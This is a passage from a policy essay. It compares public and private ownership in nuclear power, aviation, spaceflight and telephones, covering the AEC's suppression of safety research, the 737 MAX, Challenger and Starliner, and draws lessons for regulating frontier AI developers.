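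The AEC's structure had shaped the decision long before the commissioners made it. Milton Shaw's division developed new reactors and also controlled research on the safety of existing ones. From 1965 to 1968 it diverted or failed to spend $12 million that Congress had approved for safety research, according to the journal *Science*. In tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the peak temperature that the interim criteria allowed. The AEC stopped funding those experiments the same month it issued the criteria.

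Shaw's office also reviewed safety reports before publication. J. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety for the contractor in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had been forced to cut almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real cooling systems. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice as a way to keep out speculation.

Dissent was also bad for careers. Morris Rosen, a senior AEC regulator, and his deputy Robert Colmar warned the task force on 1 June 1971 that the performance of cooling systems was too uncertain to be a clear basis for licensing. By January 1972, Rosen had lost his post and Colmar had asked for a transfer. Haire lost his position after testifying, amid denials that this was a reprisal.

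Much of this became known only because environmental groups pressed for public hearings, which took up 135 days from early 1972 and filled more than 22,000 pages. An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. Dan Ford, a young economist working with the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked Shaw which documents he had consulted for his testimony, and Shaw could not recall any. The final rule made small but important changes to the criteria.

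When researchers ran loss-of-coolant tests on a larger reactor in Idaho, starting in the late 1970s, the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. The AEC may therefore have been right about the cooling systems, but it could not have known this in 1971, partly because it had neglected the necessary research.

Commitment to a national programme was enough to make the AEC's officials hide bad news, even without a profit motive. The weak financial incentives that Williamson counts as a safeguard did not prevent this.

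### The split of 1974

Congress had considered separating promotion from regulation after the Lake Erie dispute, but its staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1971 a new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's battles, but the same commissioners still handled both promotion and regulation.

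The break-up came after the energy crisis of 1973–74, when Nixon asked for a new agency to concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. The United States therefore created its independent nuclear regulator partly to speed up licensing. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January. The AEC's research and development work went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

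The NRC's independence, which extended to public operators, made it harder for development goals to override a safety judgement. In March 1975 a technician at Browns Ferry, a plant owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cable insulation. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The NRC could examine the accident without having to defend the plant's owner.

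Some evidence suggests that closer scrutiny improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American licensing, found that reactors with longer reviews for their operating licences later had fewer reportable safety events. The result held after controlling for many other factors, but it is a correlation, and an unmeasured improvement in design could explain part of it.

One objection is that a regulator with no stake in new plants will delay good ones. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform the NRC in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, up to a 2024 law and an executive order by President Trump. They find that the current reforms are making the agency more efficient, but warn that badly targeted changes could damage public confidence.

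### Four accidents

Two of the four best-known reactor accidents happened under state ownership and two under private ownership. The table compares their releases of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid. The Three Mile Island figure comes from Walker and Wellock, and the others are rounded from later scientific reconstructions.

| Accident | Operator | Safety overseer | Iodine-131 released (curies) |
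|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | UK Atomic Energy Authority (state) | None outside the Authority | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Three Mile Island, US, 1979 | Metropolitan Edison (private) | The NRC | Under 20 |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Electricity ministry (state) | A weak state inspectorate | About 48 million |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Tokyo Electric Power (private) | An agency of the ministry that promoted nuclear power | 3 to 14 million |

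Three Mile Island released very little radiation because its containment building held. Windscale and Chernobyl had no containment building, and Fukushima's containment failed. A regulator can require containment from any owner, public or private, so the table is poor evidence that private ownership itself makes reactors safer.

The Windscale reactors made plutonium for British bombs. The government was in a hurry to test a hydrogen bomb, and engineers loaded the reactors with extra materials for it, which reduced the safety margin. In October 1957 the fuel in one reactor caught fire during a routine heating of its graphite core. Officials had milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland poured away. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full inquiry report, fearing that publishing it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the report stayed secret until 1988.

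State ownership brought the military deadline and made the secrecy easier. But an air-cooled graphite reactor, which scientists still understood poorly, would have been dangerous under any owner. John Cockcroft, a scientist in the state programme, had also insisted on expensive chimney filters that many colleagues thought unnecessary, and the filters trapped much of the radioactive dust.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not show this clearly, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. Private ownership probably contributed, because few American utilities owned more than one or two reactors and each learned mainly from its own mistakes. The NRC could have informed all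 of them, but it had also failed to do so.

The Chernobyl operators had switched off safety systems for a test when they lost control of the reactor. Walker and Wellock stress the operators' mistakes. An international review in 1992 gave more weight to the reactor's design. The reactor was unstable at low power, and inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. Soviet designers had seen warning signs at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975, but the plant crews did not get a proper explanation.

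The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected its reactors, and no independent court or newspaper could force it to disclose a fault. State ownership mattered mainly in combination with that secrecy. France has run a large reactor fleet under a mostly state-owned company without an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

Tokyo Electric calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at Fukushima could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant's defences were designed for. It asked for more studies and did not build a higher wall. In March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres disabled the emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The company's wish to avoid a costly upgrade plausibly contributed to the disaster. A parliamentary commission also blamed the regulator, which it said had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control.

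The Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its builders had placed it about 14 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. Both plants belonged to private utilities under the same regulator, so ownership cannot explain the difference. After the accident, Japan created a more independent regulator and took majority control of Tokyo Electric, which could not have paid the compensation by itself. The state had therefore carried much of the financial risk even though the plant was privately owned.

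### Hanford and the Navy's reactors

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for American weapons from 1944. The government owned the site, and DuPont and then General Electric ran it under contract. Hanford's plants released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131, mostly during normal operation in the early years. This was more than ten times the release from the Windscale fire. In 1949 the site deliberately released several thousand curies to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production, and local people did not learn of it until 1986. Hanford also left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. About a third of the tanks are known or suspected to have leaked, and the clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

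DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so the profit motive is a poor explanation for the early releases. The AEC set the production targets, owned the site and judged its safety, so the official who could have refused a harmful shortcut worked for the agency that wanted the plutonium. Outside regulators had little influence until the 1980s. In 1989, Washington State and the Environmental Protection Agency secured a clean-up agreement with deadlines.

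The US Navy's reactor programme also combines state ownership with private contractors, but its record is much better. It has operated reactors at sea since 1955 and, by its own account, has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for over three decades, with authority in both the Navy and the AEC. He controlled design, suppliers and training, and interviewed officer candidates himself. His successors have eight-year terms, long enough that they have to deal with the results of their own decisions. The crews sleep a short distance from the reactor, so much of the harm from an accident would fall on the Navy itself.

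The programme largely regulates itself, although the NRC's experts review new designs. This suggests that an expert organisation with a narrow task and a strong interest of its own in safety does not always need an independent regulator. State ownership does not guarantee those conditions. In 1961, eight sailors died of radiation within weeks of an accident on the Soviet submarine K-19, and a US Army reactor in Idaho exploded, killing three men.

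Rickover's methods did not guarantee them either. Milton Shaw, who had worked for Rickover before taking over the AEC's reactor division, shared his belief in strong central control. Shaw used that control to serve a development programme whose risks fell mostly on other people.

### What happened when American plants changed hands

There have been too few nuclear accidents to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of design, management and luck. The deregulation of American electricity markets came closer to an experiment. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. Before a sale, state regulators usually set prices that covered the utility's costs and a return on its investment, however well the reactor ran. Afterwards, the owner sold power on a competitive market and lost revenue whenever the reactor was idle.

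*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) uses forty years of monthly data to compare the output of reactors before and after they were sold with that of reactors that utilities kept. Deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. Davis and Wolfram estimate that the extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion and avoided almost 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide each year. A typical two-reactor plant would bring in about $52 million more a year, almost all of it profit, if it ran 85% of the time instead of 80%.

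The same pressure could have led owners to postpone repairs. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). She found that safety improved on various measures after the sales. In a summary for general readers, she says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. She suggests that managers in a competitive market want to avoid safety incidents because these are bad for business.

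Davis and Wolfram also found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Chance could explain the fall (p = 0.09), but they could reject an increase of more than about 5%. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research, and found much smaller and less significant effects on safety. There is therefore fairly good evidence that routine safety did not deteriorate much, but only weak evidence that it improved.

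These studies cannot settle the choice between government and company provision. Most of the sellers were already private, so the sales mainly show the effect of giving private owners a stronger profit motive. The outcome measures also favour profit-driven owners, who have a reason to avoid emergency shutdowns because they lose money immediately. An owner can avoid shutdowns and still neglect a rare danger, as Tokyo Electric did with its sea wall, and the neglect might not appear in the data for decades.

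A rise in reported events can also simply mean better reporting. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring at French plants made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how much care they took over safety.

### How the industry polices itself

After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect each plant and grade it against standards the industry helped write. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants, who know where problems are likely to be. Between inspections, INPO collects data on equipment, output and incidents. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that managers can compare their plant's results with the rest of the industry. If the gaps are large enough, INPO writes up a formal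 area for improvement.

INPO has no legal power to punish anyone. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, says its influence comes partly from the direct involvement of chief executives, who attend the debriefings after inspections. INPO gives plants numerical grades, and a poor grade brings pressure from the rest of the industry. If a company resists, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or a shutdown, according to slides published by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 1988 the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric left after INPO sent the board a severe letter about its Peach Bottom plant. INPO's reports are confidential, which encourages candour but prevents the public from checking them.

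Insurance adds a financial penalty, because a plant's grade affects its premium. Congress had also changed Price-Anderson so that every reactor owner could have to pay for an accident at one plant. By 1987 the Act required about $660 million of financial protection (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the NRC, argues that this shared liability made the plants one another's insurers and so led them to create INPO. He probably overstates the role of insurance, because the utilities also knew that another serious accident could turn the public and Congress against all of them.

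Peer pressure works alongside the law, since the NRC can still order a plant to close. Claims Journal (2010) reported that a presidential commission considering a similar body for offshore drilling after the BP oil spill also saw it as an addition to strong federal regulation. Newcomers may not feel the same pressure. The established utilities built INPO, which depends on their cooperation, and Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining.

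### Applying the nuclear record to AI

The AEC's failures could easily recur in a public AI laboratory, particularly one whose mission is to stay ahead of a foreign rival. Public ownership won't protect safety testers if the head of development controls their budget, edits their reports and decides their promotions. The same arrangement is just as dangerous inside a company. In either case, the people responsible for the launch should not control the safety team's budget or its right to publish.

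Like the builders of large reactors in the 1960s, developers of frontier models build systems bigger than any they have operated and have to infer from smaller ones how these will behave. The failed Idaho tests are a good reason to test safeguards under realistic conditions before relying on them. They are a weaker guide to how long a review should take. An eighteen-month licensing review is tolerable for a large reactor, which takes years to build and runs for decades, but an AI model could be obsolete by the time such a review ended.

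Reactors are also much easier to inspect than AI systems. The United States had 103 reactors at known sites, and after Three Mile Island the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at each site. Copies of an AI model may be running at sites that no inspector knows about. Investigators can measure a radioactive release and usually trace it to its source, but they may struggle to tell whether, or how much, an AI system contributed to a fraud or a cyberattack.

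Copying INPO would be even harder. Most of the utilities that founded it had regional monopolies and lost little by sharing operating data. AI companies compete for the same customers, and details of a failure may reveal how a model works. They also have no shared insurance pool that would make each company pay for another's disaster. Liability for AI harm is also much less settled than liability for a reactor accident.

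The largest difference may be how an accident affects income. A reactor stops earning money as soon as it shuts down, which helps explain why stronger profit incentives did not noticeably harm routine safety. An AI service with a dangerous flaw can keep earning money while other people suffer the damage. A regulator could partly recreate the nuclear incentive by suspending a model after a serious incident until the developer fixed the cause, as long as the developer could not avoid suspension by failing to report it.

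## Aviation and spaceflight: state builders, private builders and the certifier

In 1924 the British government commissioned two giant airships to the same specification, one from a private company and one from its own works. Few other episodes come so close to a controlled comparison of state and private engineering. Later cases in aviation and spaceflight are harder to compare, but they help separate the effect of ownership from those of contracts, competition and independent checks.

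### R100 and R101

The British government wanted airships to carry mail and passengers to India, Canada and other parts of the empire faster than ships could. A subsidiary of the arms maker Vickers built R100 in Yorkshire for a fixed price, while the Air Ministry's Royal Airship Works at Cardington, near Bedford, built R101. People called them the Capitalist Airship and the Socialist Airship, although taxpayers funded both.

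The private team had more freedom to change its plans. The original plan was to use diesel engines, because petrol vapour was a fire risk in hot countries. According to *Flight Testing the Titanic* (Gratton, 2015), R100's designers judged the diesels too heavy and bought second-hand Rolls-Royce petrol engines. The ministry did not let its own designers do the same. R101's five engines weighed about 20 tons, twice as much as R100's six.

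R101 was 8.6 tons heavier than its designers had estimated and could not lift enough fuel to reach India. They loosened the harness around the gasbags to make room for more hydrogen, but the bags rubbed against the frame and developed holes. Later they added a 45-foot section with another gasbag. The outer cover was also failing. To save time, the works had varnished much of the linen before fitting it, and by early 1930 the best samples could bear only 85 pounds per foot, while the calculated load at 76 miles per hour was 143 pounds. The works replaced most of the cover but kept some older fabric near the nose that it thought was sound.

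These problems don't prove that the state's engineers were worse. The ministry wanted R101 to try out new ideas, while R100 followed German practice more closely. R100 also had a deteriorating cover and a payload too small to make money. *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015) reproduces comments by one of R101's engineers, who pointed out that the works had tested its gas valves much more thoroughly than the R100 team tested theirs.

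The pressure to fly came from Lord Thomson, the Secretary of State for Air, who had started the airship programme and wanted to fly to India and back before an imperial conference in London ended. The prime minister had hinted that Thomson might become Viceroy of India. Thomson had promised in public that nobody would press the technical staff to fly before they were ready. But according to Gratton, officials softened their staff's doubts each time they passed them upwards, so Thomson heard mild concern at most.

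The ministry also certified its own airship. In July 1930 its inspector at Cardington, F. W. McWade, wrote that he could not recommend extending R101's permit to fly until the works dealt with the rubbing gasbags. The head of inspection, who knew little about airships, asked the director of airship development for advice. The director, whose own project McWade was criticising, replied that padding would be enough. The captain later planned a 24-hour trial of the enlarged ship, but it lasted less than 17 hours and did not include a run at full speed. The ministry issued a certificate of airworthiness the next day.

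R101 left for India on the evening of 4 October 1930 in worsening weather, with Thomson and several of the captain's superiors on board. It came down near Beauvais in northern France soon after two in the morning and burned, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard. The official inquiry concluded that gas had escaped from the forward bags, probably after the cover tore near the nose. It also concluded that R101 would not have left that evening if not for reasons of public policy.

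J. T. C. Moore-Brabazon, one of the inquiry's assessors, wrote in notes that Davison quotes that nobody in the ministry had an independent power of veto, and that R101 had never undergone the contract trials R100 had to pass. The ministry tested R100 before accepting it from Vickers, but the ministry's own works had no outside customer to test R101. Private ownership therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the builder such a customer. R100 flew to Montreal and back that summer, a trip Davison calls risky but commendable. A single pair of airships cannot show much more about private ownership, because R101 might have survived if it had waited a day for better weather.

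The best-known account of the two airships, Nevil Shute's autobiography *Slide Rule* (1954), is harsher on the state and portrays R101 as extravagant and overambitious. Shute had been R100's chief calculator. T. R. Cave-Browne-Cave, who was responsible for R101's engines, called the book unreliable, and Shute later admitted that many of his criticisms were unfair. Each man had reason to defend the airship he had worked on, but the evidence that nobody could veto the flight does not depend on either of them.

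### The Army flies the mail

In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' air mail contracts after a Senate investigation into how his predecessor's postmaster general had shared them out among the large airlines. The US Army Air Corps took over on 19 February with about ten days to prepare, whereas the Royal Airship Works had six years to prepare its airship. The Corps had 66 major accidents before the airlines returned a few months later, and 13 airmen died.

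The death toll exaggerates the effect of the takeover, since only five of the 13 men died on flights carrying mail. Accidents killed 54 Air Corps members in 1934, compared with 46 the year before and 47 the year after, so the operation may have added seven or eight deaths to the usual number. This was still a terrible result for a service the airlines had been running routinely.

The weather was extremely bad that winter. Few Army pilots had much practice flying at night or by instruments, and many of their aircraft had open cockpits and poor equipment for either. The airlines' pilots also knew the routes. The government had gained this kind of experience when the Post Office flew the mail with its own pilots from 1918 to 1927, but it had since handed the routes to contractors.

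The accidents are therefore better evidence against a sudden transfer than against public operation. A government that seized an AI company in an emergency would face a similar danger if the company's engineers left and officials had to run an unfamiliar system. Keeping the staff would reduce the danger, but a state cannot easily force researchers to keep working well.

### How a regulator certifies an airliner

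State and private builders now both need outside approval before an airliner can enter service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three main approvals. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the safety rules. A production certificate allows a factory to build copies of that design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Airlines, pilots and mechanics need separate approvals.

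The type certificate takes the most work. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it has met them. The manufacturer then does most of the tests and calculations, FAA engineers review the results they consider most important, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft.

An airliner has too many parts for officials to check them all, so the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing in the late 2010s, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. Delegation avoids long waits and means that people who know the design well do the checking. But these employees depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and promotions.

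### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 because a more efficient Airbus was attracting its customers. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes it as the twelfth derivative of the 737. The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing type certificate, a process that focuses on changes from the earlier design.

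The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving part of the tail. The first version could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds, where a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Important FAA staff did not know how much the system had changed. By then the FAA had delegated much of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing.

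Boeing also persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push down the noses of two new aircraft until they crashed, one in Indonesia and the other in Ethiopia, killing 346 people in total.

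WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports that a congressional committee's Democratic staff blamed technical and management errors at Boeing and oversight lapses at the FAA. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA warned pilots but left the MAX in service. After the second crash, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Their regulators had less to do with Boeing and had not been the first to approve the design.

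Congress tightened the rules in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it must review new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate work on them. Congress kept delegation, and had some reason to, since American flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it.

Boeing behaved like the private owner in Hart and colleagues' model, who keeps the savings while others bear much of the damage. The FAA was supposed to prevent this, but it did not understand the change and so could not object to it. AI developers also release revised versions of approved products, often within months. A review limited to the changes a developer describes could miss one that makes an old component dangerous. An outside evaluator working inside an AI company would be more likely to notice such a change, if the company did not control the evaluator's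 pay or access.

### Who should run air traffic control

The FAA regulates manufacturers and airlines, but it also runs American air traffic control and regulates its own controllers. Canada had the same arrangement until 1996, when its government sold the air navigation system for C$1.5 billion to Nav Canada, a private non-profit company with no shareholders. Airlines, other aircraft owners, unions and the government choose most of its directors. Transport Canada, the ministry that used to run the service, still regulates its safety.

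Nav Canada charges its users and can borrow against that income, so it can buy equipment without waiting for a yearly budget. The FAA depends on Congress for much of its money, and government shutdowns interrupt its training and modernisation. But Nav Canada's income falls when traffic does. When the pandemic cut air traffic in 2020, Nav Canada raised its charges by almost 30%.

In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office studied five countries, including Canada, Germany and New Zealand, that had made air traffic control a separate business. It found that they had kept the service safe while controlling costs and modernising. Germany and New Zealand had kept the new company in state ownership, so a government can separate the operator from the regulator without privatising either.

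The FAA created an internal office in 2005 to oversee its air traffic controllers, but a collision in January 2025 showed the limits of self-supervision. An Army helicopter hit a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in about three years of the FAA's own data. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route, which passed beneath the approach to a runway.

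A separate regulator might have demanded a change, but having one does not always prevent accidents. Switzerland's air traffic company, Skyguide, already had an outside regulator in 2002 when two aircraft under its control collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One controller was handling two workstations while technicians worked on the equipment. Canada's reform changed ownership, funding and oversight at the same time, so its results cannot show how much each change contributed.

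### What Falcon 9 would have cost

Space programmes offer better evidence on contracts. NASA, the American space agency, has long paid companies to build its rockets, usually under cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. The contractor therefore has little reason to save. In 2006, for deliveries to the International Space Station, NASA instead offered companies fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones, expected them to invest their own money and let them keep the vehicles they built. SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket under this programme.

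NASA (2011) used a cost model to estimate that developing Falcon 9, including one rocket ready to fly, would have cost $3,977 million under NASA's traditional approach and $1,659 million under an approach closer to SpaceX's. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on its smaller predecessor, Falcon 1, which contributed to Falcon 9's design. NASA verified these figures.

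The traditional estimate is therefore about ten times the actual cost, but this ratio overstates SpaceX's savings. Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much* reports that NASA later revised the estimates to $1.4 billion for the traditional approach and $443 million for the commercial one, partly because of SpaceX's early success with Falcon 1. The revised traditional estimate is roughly three and a half times what SpaceX spent. Part of the remaining gap may come from SpaceX's engineers and its practice of making its own parts, but NASA admitted it could not easily tell why the company had spent so little.

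Private contractors would have built the rocket under either approach, so the estimates compare two ways of paying companies, not a company with a government workshop. Companies built the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, under cost-plus contracts. The Space Review puts the production cost at $2.5 billion per rocket, excluding the crew capsule and ground systems. Congress also required the builders to reuse Space Shuttle parts and suppliers, which limited their freedom to find cheaper ones.

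SpaceX used its freedom to land and reuse the first stage of Falcon 9, something NASA had not asked for, and it kept most of the benefit. This is the strongest evidence from aviation or spaceflight for the view that an owner who can adopt ideas without permission will look for more of them. NASA deserves some of the credit, since it was an early customer and supplied money and technical help.

Competition protected NASA when a company failed. Rocketplane Kistler, another of the firms NASA had chosen in 2006, could not raise enough private money and missed its milestones. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million and used the remaining funds to bring in a replacement. A public laboratory that could expect the government to cover its overruns would probably have been harder to drop.

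### Challenger and Columbia

NASA operated the Space Shuttle with extensive help from contractors and decided when the Shuttle was safe to fly. No outside regulator could stop a launch.

On the night before Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's executives withdrew it. A seal failed soon after lift-off and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's profit motive had made NASA's pressure to launch more dangerous.

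Nobody consulted NASA's safety staff that night. At some centres, safety staff answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles over the programme's 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much more accurate.

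NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters after the Challenger accident killed seven astronauts in 1986. In January 2003, insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images that might have shown the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts aboard. The investigation board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Managers were under pressure to meet a deadline for the space station, and the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

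The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules. It cited the Navy's reactor programme as an example of how a state operator could do better. Gratton sees a strong resemblance between Challenger and R101, because in both cases staff concerns did not reach decision-makers in a usable form. The accidents were more than fifty years apart, and the organisation behind Challenger had far more expertise than the one behind R101.

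### Starliner under a fixed-price contract

NASA stopped flying the shuttle in 2011 and turned to companies to carry its astronauts. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for the same task. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner first did so in June 2024, and Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the programme.

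That flight almost went badly wrong. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station, forcing one of its two astronauts to steer by hand, and that helium leaked from seven of eight manifolds. The capsule docked, but NASA later brought it home without its crew. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck at space* reports that the astronauts, who had expected to be away for about ten days, returned on a Crew Dragon after 286.

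In February 2026 NASA placed the flight in its most serious category of mishap. Its investigators found that Boeing had supervised its subcontractors poorly and left gaps in hardware testing. They also blamed NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which had limited what the agency knew, and the culture of its crew programme, which put the success of its providers ahead of technical rigour even though NASA owned neither capsule.

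A fixed-price contract gives the contractor a reason to spend less, including on tests the customer may never see. SpaceX worked under the same kind of contract and did much better, so fixed prices alone do not explain Starliner's faults. But they make it more important for the customer to have its own engineers watching the work.

Starliner has still not returned to flight. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reported in late October that the capsule was fully assembled for an uncrewed cargo flight scheduled for January 2027, with the next crew due to fly in 2028. Repairs and the approval of a new launch rocket will cost NASA about $359 million, according to WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026), so taxpayers are paying for part of the delay despite the fixed price. NASA wants a second provider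 partly because SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon.

### Which differences came from ownership

Ownership mostly changed the source of the pressure to proceed. Thomson wanted to impress a conference, NASA had a space station to build, and Boeing had customers who did not want to pay for training. In all three cases, some of the people who judged safety answered to people who wanted to go ahead. Having someone independent who could refuse permission mattered more than whether the builder was public or private. That person also had to understand the technology, which R101's head of inspection did not, and know what the builder had changed.

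Cost and inventiveness depended more on the type of contract than on whether the builder was public or private. Companies working for NASA were expensive when it reimbursed their costs, while SpaceX built cheaply and inventively under fixed prices that let it keep what it saved. A government that hired an AI company on cost-plus terms could therefore find it as careless with money as a public developer. But fixed prices suit new frontier models poorly because the results of training are so hard to specify.

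Competition had mixed effects on safety. Fear of losing sales to Airbus encouraged Boeing to rush the MAX and play down its differences from older 737s. But NASA could send Starliner home empty because it had another way to bring the astronauts back. A government that relied on a single AI provider, whether a company or its own national project, would find it much harder to switch off a model that had become dangerous.

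## Telephones, satellites and the internet: investment, access and invention

For much of the twentieth century, most countries had a single telephone provider, usually the post office. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that by 1913 the United States was the only major country whose telephones were not in public hands. The history of telephone networks is more useful for studying who invests, who gets service and who invents. It is a poor guide to safety because the networks seldom cause deaths.

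### The Post Office takes over the wires, 1918–1919

Albert Burleson, President Wilson's Postmaster General, had wanted the government to own the telephone and telegraph systems since 1913. He used the First World War to press his case, telling Congress that spies might use the wires and that a strike could paralyse them. In July 1918 Congress allowed the president to take control of the systems for the duration of the war if he judged it necessary for national security. Wilson had promised to do so only if telegraph workers went on strike, but he took control within a week of signing the measure.

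The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone network, so Burleson ordered managers and employees to carry on as before. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Under his generous contract with AT&T, which dominated the industry, the government agreed to pay the company's taxes and maintain its dividend of $8 a share, so the Treasury took on the risk.

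Supporters of public ownership had expected lower charges because the state did not need to make a profit. Four weeks after the takeover, Burleson introduced an installation fee of $5 to $15 to discourage new orders while labour and materials were scarce. He cut the fee to $3.50 after the armistice. In January 1919 he raised long-distance rates by 20%, with large discounts at night, and in March he approved higher local rates. Together the increases came to about $50 million a year. Courts in ten states blocked some of them until the Supreme Court ruled for the government in June. The system still lost money, and the government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million.

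Wartime inflation explains much of this. AT&T's payroll rose from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper doubled between 1914 and 1917. Nathan Kingsbury, a vice-president of AT&T, told Congress that the government lost money because costs rose faster than it could raise rates. He also said that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations. The same people managed the network before, during and after the takeover, so the episode is a weak test of state management.

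By the summer of 1919 the takeover had few defenders left. Customers resented the higher rates, and state regulators had lost their power to set them. The unions found it harder to bargain with an employer who considered strikes against the government illegitimate. The government returned the wires at the end of July, a year after taking them.

Burleson's policy on mergers may have had a longer effect. In 1913 AT&T had settled an antitrust dispute partly by promising to stop buying competitors. Burleson thought competition between telephone companies was wasteful and encouraged them to merge. He approved 34 mergers, and in 1921 Congress made further ones easier. AT&T's market share rose from below half in 1907 to 80% by 1934. Janson and Yoo consider Burleson a significant cause of this private monopoly. Thirty-four mergers seem too few to explain much of it directly, but they marked a change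 in the government's attitude.

Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run communications networks best when the technology is stable, the risks are well defined and little new investment is needed. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. But one year of wartime control, with private managers still in charge, is weak evidence for such a general rule.

### A state monopoly and a private one

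In Britain, the Post Office already had a monopoly on the telegraph when the telephone arrived. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* recounts how a court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a telegraph, so private firms needed Post Office licences and had to pay it a tenth of their revenue. The Post Office bought out the last large private company when its licence expired at the end of 1911. It then cut some rates, which made public ownership more attractive to Americans.

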